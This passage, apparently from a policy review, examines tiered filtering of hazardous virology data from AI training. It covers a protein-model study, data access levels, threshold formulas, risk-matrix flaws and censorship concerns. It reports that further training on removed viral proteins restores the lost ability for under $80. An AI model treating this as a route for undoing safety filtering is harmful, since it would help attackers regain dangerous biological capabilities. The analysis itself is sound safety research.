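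| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% | 8M to 650M |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 8M to 650M |
| 4 | Proteins of human viruses on official control lists | n/a | n/a | None |
| 5 | Proteins of influenza A | n/a | n/a | None |

More than four-fifths of the data that tier 0 removes is non-viral. The researchers included it in the tier because a model might learn about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms.

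They tested the models on three tasks. In the simplest, the model predicts each hidden amino acid in proteins it hasn't seen. If $x^{(i)}$ is a protein with position $i$ hidden, and $A$ is the set of positions tested, the loss on that protein is

$$c(x)=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\log p\bigl(x_i\mid x^{(i)}\bigr),$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An extra 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 10% less probability.

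The second task is to predict the effects of mutations. The model scores each mutation by comparing the probabilities of the original and the changed amino acid, and the researchers check whether its ranking agrees with laboratory measurements. The third task is to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds, even though they are far apart in its sequence. A simple classifier makes this prediction from the model's internal activity.

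### What the protein models lost

Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, and the effect grew with model size. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats.

Results on the other tasks were similar, but only in larger models. Predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins got significantly worse at 650 million and 3 billion parameters, where their rank correlation with the measurements fell by 0.068 and 0.124 (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement). With the tier 1 filter, contact predictions for viral proteins got worse by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models, while predictions for non-viral proteins improved slightly in the two largest.

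The tier 1 model fell further behind the unfiltered model at larger sizes because larger models gain more from viral data. Scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196, but the tier 1 model's by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two models improved almost equally. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend with scale in language models, as had Roland and colleagues, which makes it more credible here.

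The results behind these averages vary widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 78% of the 3-billion-parameter tier 1 model's added loss among families with enough test sequences to compare. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues can be confident that mutation predictions got worse. In the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018 across nine sets of measurements.

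One likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so performance on them had the most room to fall. But most of the added loss falls on human viruses that aren't on the control lists. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that a filter works even though it barely affects the viruses that prompted it.

### Narrow and wide filters

At 650 million parameters, the tier 3 filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by only 0.161 nats. The tier 3 filter therefore had almost two-thirds of the tier 0 filter's effect, though the tier 0 filter's advantage grew with model size.

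However, the choice of test proteins probably makes the narrow filter look better than it should. Human-infecting viruses supply 13% of the viral proteins in the training collection but at least 28% of those in the test set, so damage to them affects the average more. The difference between the filters would probably be larger on a test set with the same share of these proteins as the training collection.

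The wide filter also did almost no collateral damage by the study's own measure, because loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. A developer who doesn't need a model to handle any virology could use tier 0. But the study's forget domain covers every virus, including those that infect only bacteria, which some researchers want to use against drug-resistant infections. Those researchers would prefer a narrower filter, provided that the model still performs well on the viruses left in the data.

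In the 650-million-parameter models with tier 2 and tier 3 filters, the damage stayed largely within the viral families that the filter had removed. Where other families seemed to be affected, they usually had few test sequences, so the estimates were noisy. This result shows that a developer can remove one part of virology from a model and keep much of the rest. It is better evidence for graded exclusion than the unlearning experiment by Li, Pan and colleagues, in which the milder and the more hazardous knowledge disappeared together.

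Protein data are unusually easy to divide, though. A public taxonomy records which virus each protein comes from, and Maiwald and colleagues could use another database to look up which viruses infect humans. A corpus of scientific papers has no such labels, and a single paper may discuss ten viruses. The tiers also divide viruses by family, and the study does not test separating dangerous from harmless data about the same family, which is the harder dual-use problem.

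### The price of recovery

Further training on the removed proteins cheaply restored nearly all of the lost ability. The most expensive case was restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at 47 to 79 US dollars. Recovering the same model's mutation predictions cost less than a third of the higher figure.

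Recovery costs more for larger models. At the same prices, restoring the ability to predict hidden amino acids costs about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and less than $2 for one with 150 million. The larger models learned faster from each batch but had a wider gap to close. The researchers think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but only after several more increases in scale. Recovery also made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

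The cost also varied between groups of viruses, and the most hazardous groups were among the cheapest to restore. At 650 million parameters, recovery cost roughly 4 to 6 dollars for the human viruses from the control lists and less than 2 dollars for influenza A, compared with about 14 or 15 dollars for viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses.

These prices exclude the work of finding and preparing suitable data. That is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but less so for subjects where good data are scarce. The effects of filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models lasted through hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about 50 dollars. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, which may be the expensive part.

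The exact figures warrant caution. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They tested a single model design, which does relatively badly on viruses for a protein model. They stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training might have increased it. There may also be ways to recover the lost ability with fewer resources, which the study didn't look for.

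The tests are also proxies for danger. A model that predicts viral amino acids well may not be able to help anyone make a dangerous virus, and no benchmark yet links scores on these tasks to biological risk. So although the results show how much a filter reduces a model's ability at these tasks, they can't yet be used to estimate how much it reduces risk.

### How the study bears on the data levels

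Maiwald and colleagues' exclusion tiers are sets of viruses, not Biosecurity Data Levels. Both scales start at 0, but Tier 0 is the widest exclusion and BDL-0 means no restriction. The study removed only plain sequence data. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' definitions, proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes would be BDL-1 and the rest BDL-0, so even the influenza A tier would be at the lowest restricted level. The proposed controls would also exempt the data because they were old and public.

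So the study can't show whether the boundaries between the levels are in the right place, or whether access controls would work. But it does make a start on the kind of research called for by BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could gain meaningful time but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it.

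One result supports controls on data. The models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and data from other families helped little. If laboratories discovered a new family and kept its sequences under managed access, models trained on public data would probably still predict its proteins poorly. Maiwald and colleagues call their findings encouraging for this kind of control, but add that its effects might be limited to the controlled families.

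The results also add to the doubt about functional data. The mutation task uses laboratory measurements of how proteins behave. Removing plain sequences made the models worse at this task, so those sequences must contain some functional information.

Functional data from non-viral proteins helped too. In one test, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter tier 0 model further on laboratory measurements of these proteins alone. This closed 63% of the gap between its viral mutation predictions and those of the original unfiltered model, and 33% on a second set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed clearly ahead. Still, measurements of non-viral proteins are BDL-0 and would stay open to everyone, which limits how well the levels could keep models ignorant about viruses.

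The low price of recovery is a reason to control the data rather than leave each developer to filter it. Filtering gives a developer who publishes a model's weights little protection if anyone can download the missing data. It is too late to fix this for known viruses. For functional data that doesn't exist yet, an attacker would have to get past the access controls or repeat the laboratory work, and either could cost far more than 80 dollars.

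### Outbreaks and other objections

COVID-19 shows how access controls could do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by the same University of Virginia academic, applies the levels to the start of the pandemic. Researchers shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it binds to human cells. Vaccine makers were using these data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this functional work would probably have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

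Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and say that policymakers should lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The academic replies that this exemption would be hardest to use when it matters most. In January 2020, nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An expert panel, which might not have met yet, would have had to decide whether an unfamiliar respiratory illness justified open data. A delay of a few weeks could have held up vaccines and diagnostics.

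The objection is weaker for the genome than for the functional data. A genome would be BDL-1, so a vaccine company would need an account and would leave a record of its downloads, but wouldn't have to wait for project approval. For functional data, the academic wants an exemption that takes effect quickly, without deliberation. The controls could lift automatically when a health agency reports an outbreak, and the panel could restore them later. This errs towards openness, and it would sometimes open data about outbreaks that never become serious.

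An automatic rule would still leave two difficulties. Vaccine designers may need older functional data on *related* viruses, which an exemption for the outbreak pathogen might not cover. The exemption would also permanently release the most sensitive data about a virus just shown to be capable of causing a pandemic. That may well be worth it during a pandemic, but restoring the controls later would protect only new data.

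Some experts object to data controls more generally. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the field, cites the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. It also reports doubts that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, since design methods often use unrelated or widely available data. The protein study only partly answers these doubts. Models depended on data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins, but the researchers didn't test them on design.

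Controls also work better against some people than others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a report by RAND, a policy research institute, which concludes that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources but may not stop states and other well-resourced groups. Those groups could presumably produce the data themselves. RAND's researchers therefore also recommend monitoring and deterrence.

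### Policy steps since February 2026

The levels would need a government body to run them, and the US was losing some of its biosecurity institutions when Bloomfield and colleagues published their proposal. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports from a workshop that several national biosecurity bodies were stood down, including the coordinating function at the White House.

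Congress has since considered several bills on biological data, but with different aims. Two bills from September 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology infrastructure and systems that hold genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They aim to protect biological data from malicious actors, and the summary does not mention grading data by what it could teach a model.

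Other bills would make biological data easier to use. The Web of Biological Data Act would give researchers a single entry point for high-quality data, especially data that the federal government funds or manages, as Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) reports. OpenAI supports this bill and two others on measurement and data standards, according to Portfolio's *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI official argued that better data and standards would help track how models' abilities and biological risks change.

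In a joint letter, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI have also asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Such a law would apply later than data controls, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical sample, however the design was made.

*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo from May 2026, is the closest of these proposals to graded access. It recommends that federal agencies replace their incompatible data-use agreements with one tiered framework, and that the Department of Energy run a pilot to unify access to federal collections. Agencies could apply the data levels through shared access rules like these, but someone would still have to decide which pathogen data belong in which tier.

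## Where to draw the lines between tiers

Each cut-off between tiers needs a reason. For a binary filter, the reason can come from comparing a document's value with the harm it could do. The same comparison can justify a middle tier, but only if a model needs fewer exposures to learn useful knowledge than to learn hazardous knowledge. The published experiments don't settle whether this is true.

### When to drop a document

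Suppose a harmless document is worth $B$ to the developer and a hazardous one costs $H$, in the same units. If a document is hazardous with probability $p$, keeping it is worth on average

$$(1-p)B-pH,$$

and dropping it is worth nothing. The developer should therefore drop it when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

With $B=1$ and $H=19$, the threshold is 5%, so the developer would drop a document that is 94% likely to be harmless.

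The formula also works in reverse. Choosing a threshold $t$ amounts to assuming that a hazardous document does $(1-t)/t$ times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Taken at face value, O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 implies a ratio of 94. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 implies a ratio of about 0.065, as if one harmless document made up for fifteen hazardous ones. They surely didn't believe that, and it's more likely that the classifier's scores aren't true probabilities for a real corpus. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless texts overestimates the probability that a document is hazardous when hazardous ones are rare. If they make up 1% of the corpus, a score of 0.939 from such a classifier means a probability of about 13%, and the implied ratio rises to more than 6.

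If a document's benefit and harm are both proportional to its weight, being unsure whether it is hazardous is not a reason to give it half weight. Suppose the document is hazardous with probability $p$, and at full weight it does harm $H$ if it is hazardous and brings benefit $B$ if it isn't. At weight $w$ its expected value is $w[(1-p)B-pH]$. The part in brackets doesn't depend on $w$, so the best weight is 1 if that part is positive and 0 if it is negative. Uncertainty alone therefore moves the threshold for excluding a document but doesn't create a middle tier.

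Uncertainty justifies paying an expert to read the documents near the threshold. If the expert could determine whether a document was harmful, the developer would keep it if it was harmless and drop it otherwise. At the 5% threshold, this is worth 0.95 per document on average, while keeping or dropping the document without review is worth nothing on average. At a probability of 0.1%, the review adds only 0.019, because the developer would have kept the document anyway.

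Severity changes $H$, which changes the threshold for removal. If $B$ stays at 1, the developer should drop a document with $H=1$ only if the probability that it is hazardous exceeds 50%, but should drop one with $H=999$ if that probability exceeds 0.1%. Severity grades can therefore be useful even when the only options are to keep or remove a document, because each grade gets its own threshold.

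$H$ also depends on how the developer will release the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models need a more conservative margin of safety, since most deployment safeguards are unavailable once anyone can download the weights. By the same reasoning, a training document has a higher $H$ if the model will be open-weight, so a developer could reasonably keep a virology paper in the corpus of a hosted model and drop it from the corpus of an open-weight one.

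### When a partial weight wins

A dual-use document has both a benefit and a cost, even when nobody is in any doubt about its content. Let $b(w)$ be the share of the benefit that the model picks up at weight $w$, and $h(w)$ the share of the harm. Both rise from 0 at $w=0$ to 1 at $w=1$. The developer wants the weight that maximises

$$V(w)=B\,b(w)-H\,h(w).$$

If $b$ and $h$ are the same curve $f$, then $V(w)=(B-H)f(w)$. The best weight is 1 when the benefit $B$ is larger and 0 when the harm $H$ is larger, whatever the shape of the curve. This holds even if the model learns very little at low weights, because it learns equally little of the useful and the harmful content.

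Now take an invented document with $B=10$ and $H=12$, so that keeping it at full weight does more harm than good. Suppose the model learns the benefit quickly, with $b=\sqrt{w}$, and the harm slowly, with $h=w^2$. Setting the derivative of $V$ to zero gives

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{w}}=24w,\qquad w=\left(\tfrac{5}{24}\right)^{2/3}\approx 0.35.$$

The table compares this case with one in which both curves are straight lines and one in which the first two curves change places.

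| Weight | Benefit learned first | Both learned alike | Harm learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| 0.35 | 4.4 | −0.7 | −5.9 |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | −1.4 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A weight of 0.35 works better than either keeping a document at full weight or dropping it if the model learns the document's benefit before its harm. If the model learns the harm first, dropping the document works best, and a middle weight is worse than full weight. In that case, a developer who chose 0.35 as a cautious compromise would have chosen nearly the worst option.

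More generally, a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 beats both extremes only if

$$\frac{1-b(w)}{1-h(w)}<\frac{H}{B}<\frac{b(w)}{h(w)}.$$

The left-hand condition must hold for downweighting to beat full weight, and the right-hand condition must hold for it to beat removal. Both can hold only if $b(w) > h(w)$. If the curves are identical, both limits equal 1 and the middle tier has no width.

These limits are also the cut-offs for a scheme with three weights. At a weight of 0.35 in the favourable case, the model gets 59% of the benefit and 12% of the harm, so the limits are about 0.47 and 4.8. The developer would keep documents at full weight if their harm is less than 0.47 times their benefit, remove them if it is more than 4.8 times, and give the rest the middle weight of 0.35. The developer can't find these cut-offs from an ordinal severity scale, because it only ranks documents and the cut-offs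 are ratios of harm to benefit.

### Which case dual-use science resembles

The favourable case could arise because a dangerous project needs many pieces of knowledge at once. Suppose it takes ten facts, and at some reduced weight the model learns each one independently with 70% probability. The chance that it learns all ten is about 3%, but a student who asks about one fact at a time still gets a right answer 70% of the time. Lowering the weight has cut the harm by 97% and the benefit by only 30%. The favourable case could also arise in subjects where the hazardous facts are rarer than the useful ones.

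However, an attacker can look up some of the missing facts. If nine of the ten are in a university library, the danger depends only on the tenth, and harm then follows the same curve as benefit. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used facts from a supplied passage well, so a model missing some facts could still help someone who supplies them. Useful research can also depend on many facts together, so a vaccine designer who gets seven right answers out of ten may be no better off than the attacker.

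A model might even learn what is harmful in a paper before it learns what is useful, because the danger could lie in one specific finding while the usefulness lies in a broad familiarity with the field that takes many documents to acquire. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models might pick up dangerous abilities from the few samples that slip through a filter. They also note that researchers could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early language model whose English training text contained occasional scraps of French. That example is ambiguous, though, because basic French is broad, elementary knowledge, the kind a developer would hope a model still learns from documents given a low weight.

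Downweighting seems most promising for documents whose hazard lies in a long procedure and whose usefulness lies in separate facts, and least promising for a short paper with one dangerous result. A developer could test this by training models with the tier at several weights and plotting their scores on proxy questions and on benign virology. The curves would probably shift with model size, since larger models learn rarer facts.

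Until someone does this, removal looks like the safer default for a tier that does more harm than good at full weight. In the invented example, a weight of 0.35 gains 4.4 if the developer is right about the curves and loses 5.9 if the curves are reversed. The developer would need to be about 57% confident of being right for that weight to produce a net gain on average.

### Four grounds for a cut-off

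Developers and regulators tend to set cut-offs using expert judgement, measurements of what models learn from a tier, classifier error rates, or existing lists of dangerous organisms. They rarely use a formula, though each of these sources can inform part of the calculation.

$H$ comes mainly from expert judgement, because nobody can observe how often a given document leads to a catastrophe. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used such judgement in *BioTIER* to sort biology questions into three sets. The narrowest covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which they would exclude from training data and have models refuse to discuss with general users. The second covers dual-use research that verified scientists could ask about. The third covers biology that a model should always discuss, including elementary questions about risky topics, which mark the safe side of the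 line. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions, and each question needed consensus approval over three rounds of review.

To defend a cut-off on this basis, a developer needs evidence that specialists working separately would put the same document in the same tier. Consensus doesn't provide that evidence, because questions that divide the reviewers are excluded, and those are likely to be the ones closest to the line. Marshall and colleagues themselves describe the current threshold of risk as a gradient, not a solid line. When experts graded answers separately for *SciHazard*, they agreed much less about overall harm than about how usable an answer was. Documents are also harder to sort than questions, since one review article may answer questions from all three sets.

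For the general public, the three sets reduce to two, because a model should refuse questions from both restricted sets. The cut-off between those two matters only where somebody checks who the user is. Using three sets is reasonable for a hosted model, but it does not support giving some documents a middle weight when training a model that everyone uses.

The most direct way to justify a tier is to train models with and without its documents and compare what they can do. Bloomfield and colleagues present their data levels as hypotheses to be tested this way. A convincing test would need repeated training runs, models near the size the developer will release, and a task that tracks real danger.

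The tier assigned to data can depend on the task used to test the effect of removing it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, their larger models got worse at predicting how mutations affect a virus's fitness and, to a lesser degree, a protein's stability. Someone who tested only stability would have put the same data in a milder tier. They also didn't train a model with only the viruses on official control lists removed, so their results don't show what drawing the line at those lists would achieve.

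If two tiers contain the same facts, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks harmless in its own test. The developer would have to remove tiers in combination to see the effect, and four tiers have 16 combinations. This would be a bigger problem with scientific papers that cite and repeat each other than with the protein models' data, because those models mostly needed data from a virus family to do well on that family.

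Classifier error rates help with $p$. They tell a developer how many harmless documents a threshold sacrifices for each hazardous one it catches, but the developer still has to say how bad each error is. The common practice of maximising F1 hides that decision. If a filter removes $R$ documents from a corpus with $N$ hazardous ones, and $T$ of the removed documents are hazardous, then

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{R+N}.$$

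F1 is twice the number of hazardous documents removed, divided by the sum of the number of documents removed and the number of hazardous documents in the data. Removing one more document with probability $p$ of being hazardous adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. Rathi and Radford's token classifier reached an F1 of 0.89. If its scores were true probabilities, the best cut-off for F1 would be near 0.45, which would be the right choice if missing a medical token were only 1.2 times as bad as removing a harmless one. That ratio is fine for an experiment on medicine, but few people would choose it for weapons knowledge.

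A cut-off set as a share of the corpus, like the two that Glarou and Jaggi used, has even less to do with hazard. If a developer doubled a corpus by adding poetry, the top 5% would contain twice as many documents, including milder ones. Both of Glarou and Jaggi's cut-offs use the same score, so a scoring mistake can also affect both responses.

A developer could put text about the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates as "select agents" in the strictest tier. Such official lists already exist and have legal force. To justify using one, the developer would need evidence that dangerous ability comes mainly from text about listed organisms. A list of organisms doesn't distinguish a history of an outbreak from a laboratory method, and some hazardous methods apply to many organisms or can be described without naming one. BioTIER includes questions about such methods, and it records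 select agents in a separate tag instead of using them to define its risk sets. A list also may not cover the data a model learns most from. In the protein study, most of the filter's effect was on human viruses outside the control lists.

Laboratory biosafety levels are a weaker analogy still. They tell people how to handle live organisms safely, and a document can't infect anyone.

### What happens to categories in use

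A careful scheme grades severity and confidence separately. An obvious next step is a table that assigns a response to each combination, which safety engineers call a risk matrix. Organisations have used risk matrices in areas ranging from construction to terrorism, with discouraging results.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined tables that rate hazards by combining their frequency and severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more frequent hazards tend to be milder, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. This relationship between frequency and severity is quite common, according to a discussion of Cox's paper on the blog Eight to Late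 (2009).

A negative correlation between classifier score and severity may well be common among hazardous documents. In the invented corpus of twelve texts, the hazardous text with the highest classifier score was the least severe, and the one with the lowest score was among the most severe. Suppose a matrix scores probability of hazard and severity from 0 to 1, with each scale split at 0.5, and severity is always 0.75 minus the probability. A document goes in the middle tier if one of its numbers is above 0.5, and in the bottom tier if neither is.

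| Document | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Middle |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Bottom |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Middle |

B gets the mildest treatment although its expected harm is more than twice that of either of the others. When the scales are related this way, the matrix assigns the milder treatment to the document with the higher expected harm in every pair from different tiers. Multiplying the two numbers would avoid this error only if the severity grades were real quantities.

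JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* reports that Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry, could not find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions. There is no scientific method for choosing the boundaries between categories, and when they varied the ranges, a small change could substantially reorder the priorities. They also note that an ordinary-looking matrix with a top category of "over 20 million dollars" puts a loss of 50 billion in the same category as a loss of 20 million.

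The last complaint matters less for a tier that the developer removes, because removal is the right response to every document above the line, however far above it the document is. It matters more for a wide middle tier, where every document gets the same weight. In the favourable example, the middle tier runs from documents with 0.47 times as much harm as benefit to documents with 4.8 times as much. The ideal weight falls from 0.66 at the mild end to 0.14 at the severe end, but the scheme gives them all 0.35.

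Cox's figure for pairs of hazards is also less worrying here, because a developer only has to choose a response for each document, not rank them all. But the instability still applies directly. A developer can check for it by moving each cut-off by one grade and seeing how much of the corpus changes tier. In the text that Minder and colleagues graded for safety, removing grades 3 and up instead of 4 and up would probably more than double the amount removed.

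### The cost of another tier

Each extra tier adds a cut-off, and the documents graders misplace are those near a cut-off. Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a grader is off by 0.05 on average. With one cut-off, about 5% of documents land in the wrong tier, and with four, about 20% do if the errors are small compared with the width of a tier.

If the tiers' weights are evenly spaced, adding cut-offs produces more mistakes but makes each one smaller. An error changes a document's weight by 1 with one cut-off but by only 0.25 with four, and the total error in weight is the same. Finer tiers therefore don't necessarily make training less accurate, but they do increase the number of documents whose placement someone could fairly dispute, and each dispute takes an expert's time. The comparison also doesn't hold when neighbouring tiers get different *kinds* of response. For example,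 a data sheet that narrowly qualifies for rewriting as a moral lesson loses far more than a quarter of its value.

Graders also tend to put documents in the middle tier that don't belong there. JPT lists a bias towards central categories among the known flaws of risk matrices. Someone who can't tell whether a virology paper deserves a 0 or a 4 can give it a 2 and never be off by more than two grades, even though the paper is certainly not a 2. An organisation also has reason to favour the middle tier, because it then doesn't have to tell scientists that it deleted their field or tell a regulator that it kept everything. If the grade is in doubt, the paper should go to a better grader instead of getting a middle weight.

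Graders may put documents in the middle tier because they are unsure how to grade them. To catch this, the developer can have graders record their confidence next to each grade and have a second grader recheck a random sample of the middle tier. If most of the sample turns out to be harmless or severe, the developer should shrink the tier.

### Who sets the tiers

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make language models safer are also building tools for censors. Their first example is data filtering. A model that never saw a historical event or a political opinion in training can't discuss it unless someone supplies the information later. They cite Financial Times reporting that Chinese AI companies filter out problematic text and build lists of keywords tied to violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power.

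They also describe a less direct effect, where Western models tend to give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because government censorship has already shaped much of the text available in it. One actor's filter can therefore change other developers' models without their agreement.

A severity scale could make political censorship easier, depending on what it measures. Maini and colleagues' rubric gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government. They wanted safer models and had no political aim, but a censor could use that grade unchanged. A scale limited to what a reader could do with technical knowledge of pathogens would be much harder to use against political speech, although officials could still stretch it to cover embarrassing research.

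Downweighting can be harder for outsiders to detect than exclusion. If a developer deletes every document about a protest, outsiders can ask the model about it and notice the gap. But a model trained on those documents at a tenth of their normal weight may just seem vague, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary weakness on an obscure subject.

Ball and Hackemann consider two replies to their argument. Governments have other ways to censor, such as banning a model outright, and in democracies the law and the courts limit abuse. They also concede that few actors can change pretraining data, because it takes enormous computing resources. Keyword lists are old and simple, and censors can use them without research on hazard tiers. Filters based on language models are a more worrying advance because they can detect viewpoints as well as words. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue,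 but they call for disclosure to independent auditors, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that no single filter determines what everyone can learn.

Published criteria would help with the first two. A developer could publish the severity scale, the size of each tier and examples from just below each cut-off, and let auditors see the rest. Publishing everything would be unwise for weapons knowledge, because an attacker could use an itemised list of removed documents to decide what to read. BioTIER's harmless questions about risky topics suggest a way round this, since they use safe examples to show where the line is.

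Appeals are the other natural safeguard. Bloomfield and colleagues want them to go to a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They again cite the National Institutes of Health as a warning, because scientists have complained that some of its decisions on access to genetic data seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking disfavoured research. The board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would include experts in law, ethics, biology and AI, and would revisit its rules regularly.

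An appeal of a tier assignment is easier to imagine for a dataset than for a web corpus, because a scientist who submits data knows its level. The author of a web page doesn't know that a classifier put the page in the bottom tier. Appeals about a corpus would probably have to concern whole classes of text, such as vaccine trials or food-safety manuals, and professional societies could bring them.

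A successful appeal can still help somewhat after training. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could add filtered dual-use material back fairly cheaply. Making the cut-offs stricter after training is harder. A developer can replace a hosted model, but Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can close an open-weight model once it is released. For open models, this favours starting with strict cut-offs and relaxing them as evidence comes in, provided that someone outside the company can force it to consider when to relax them.
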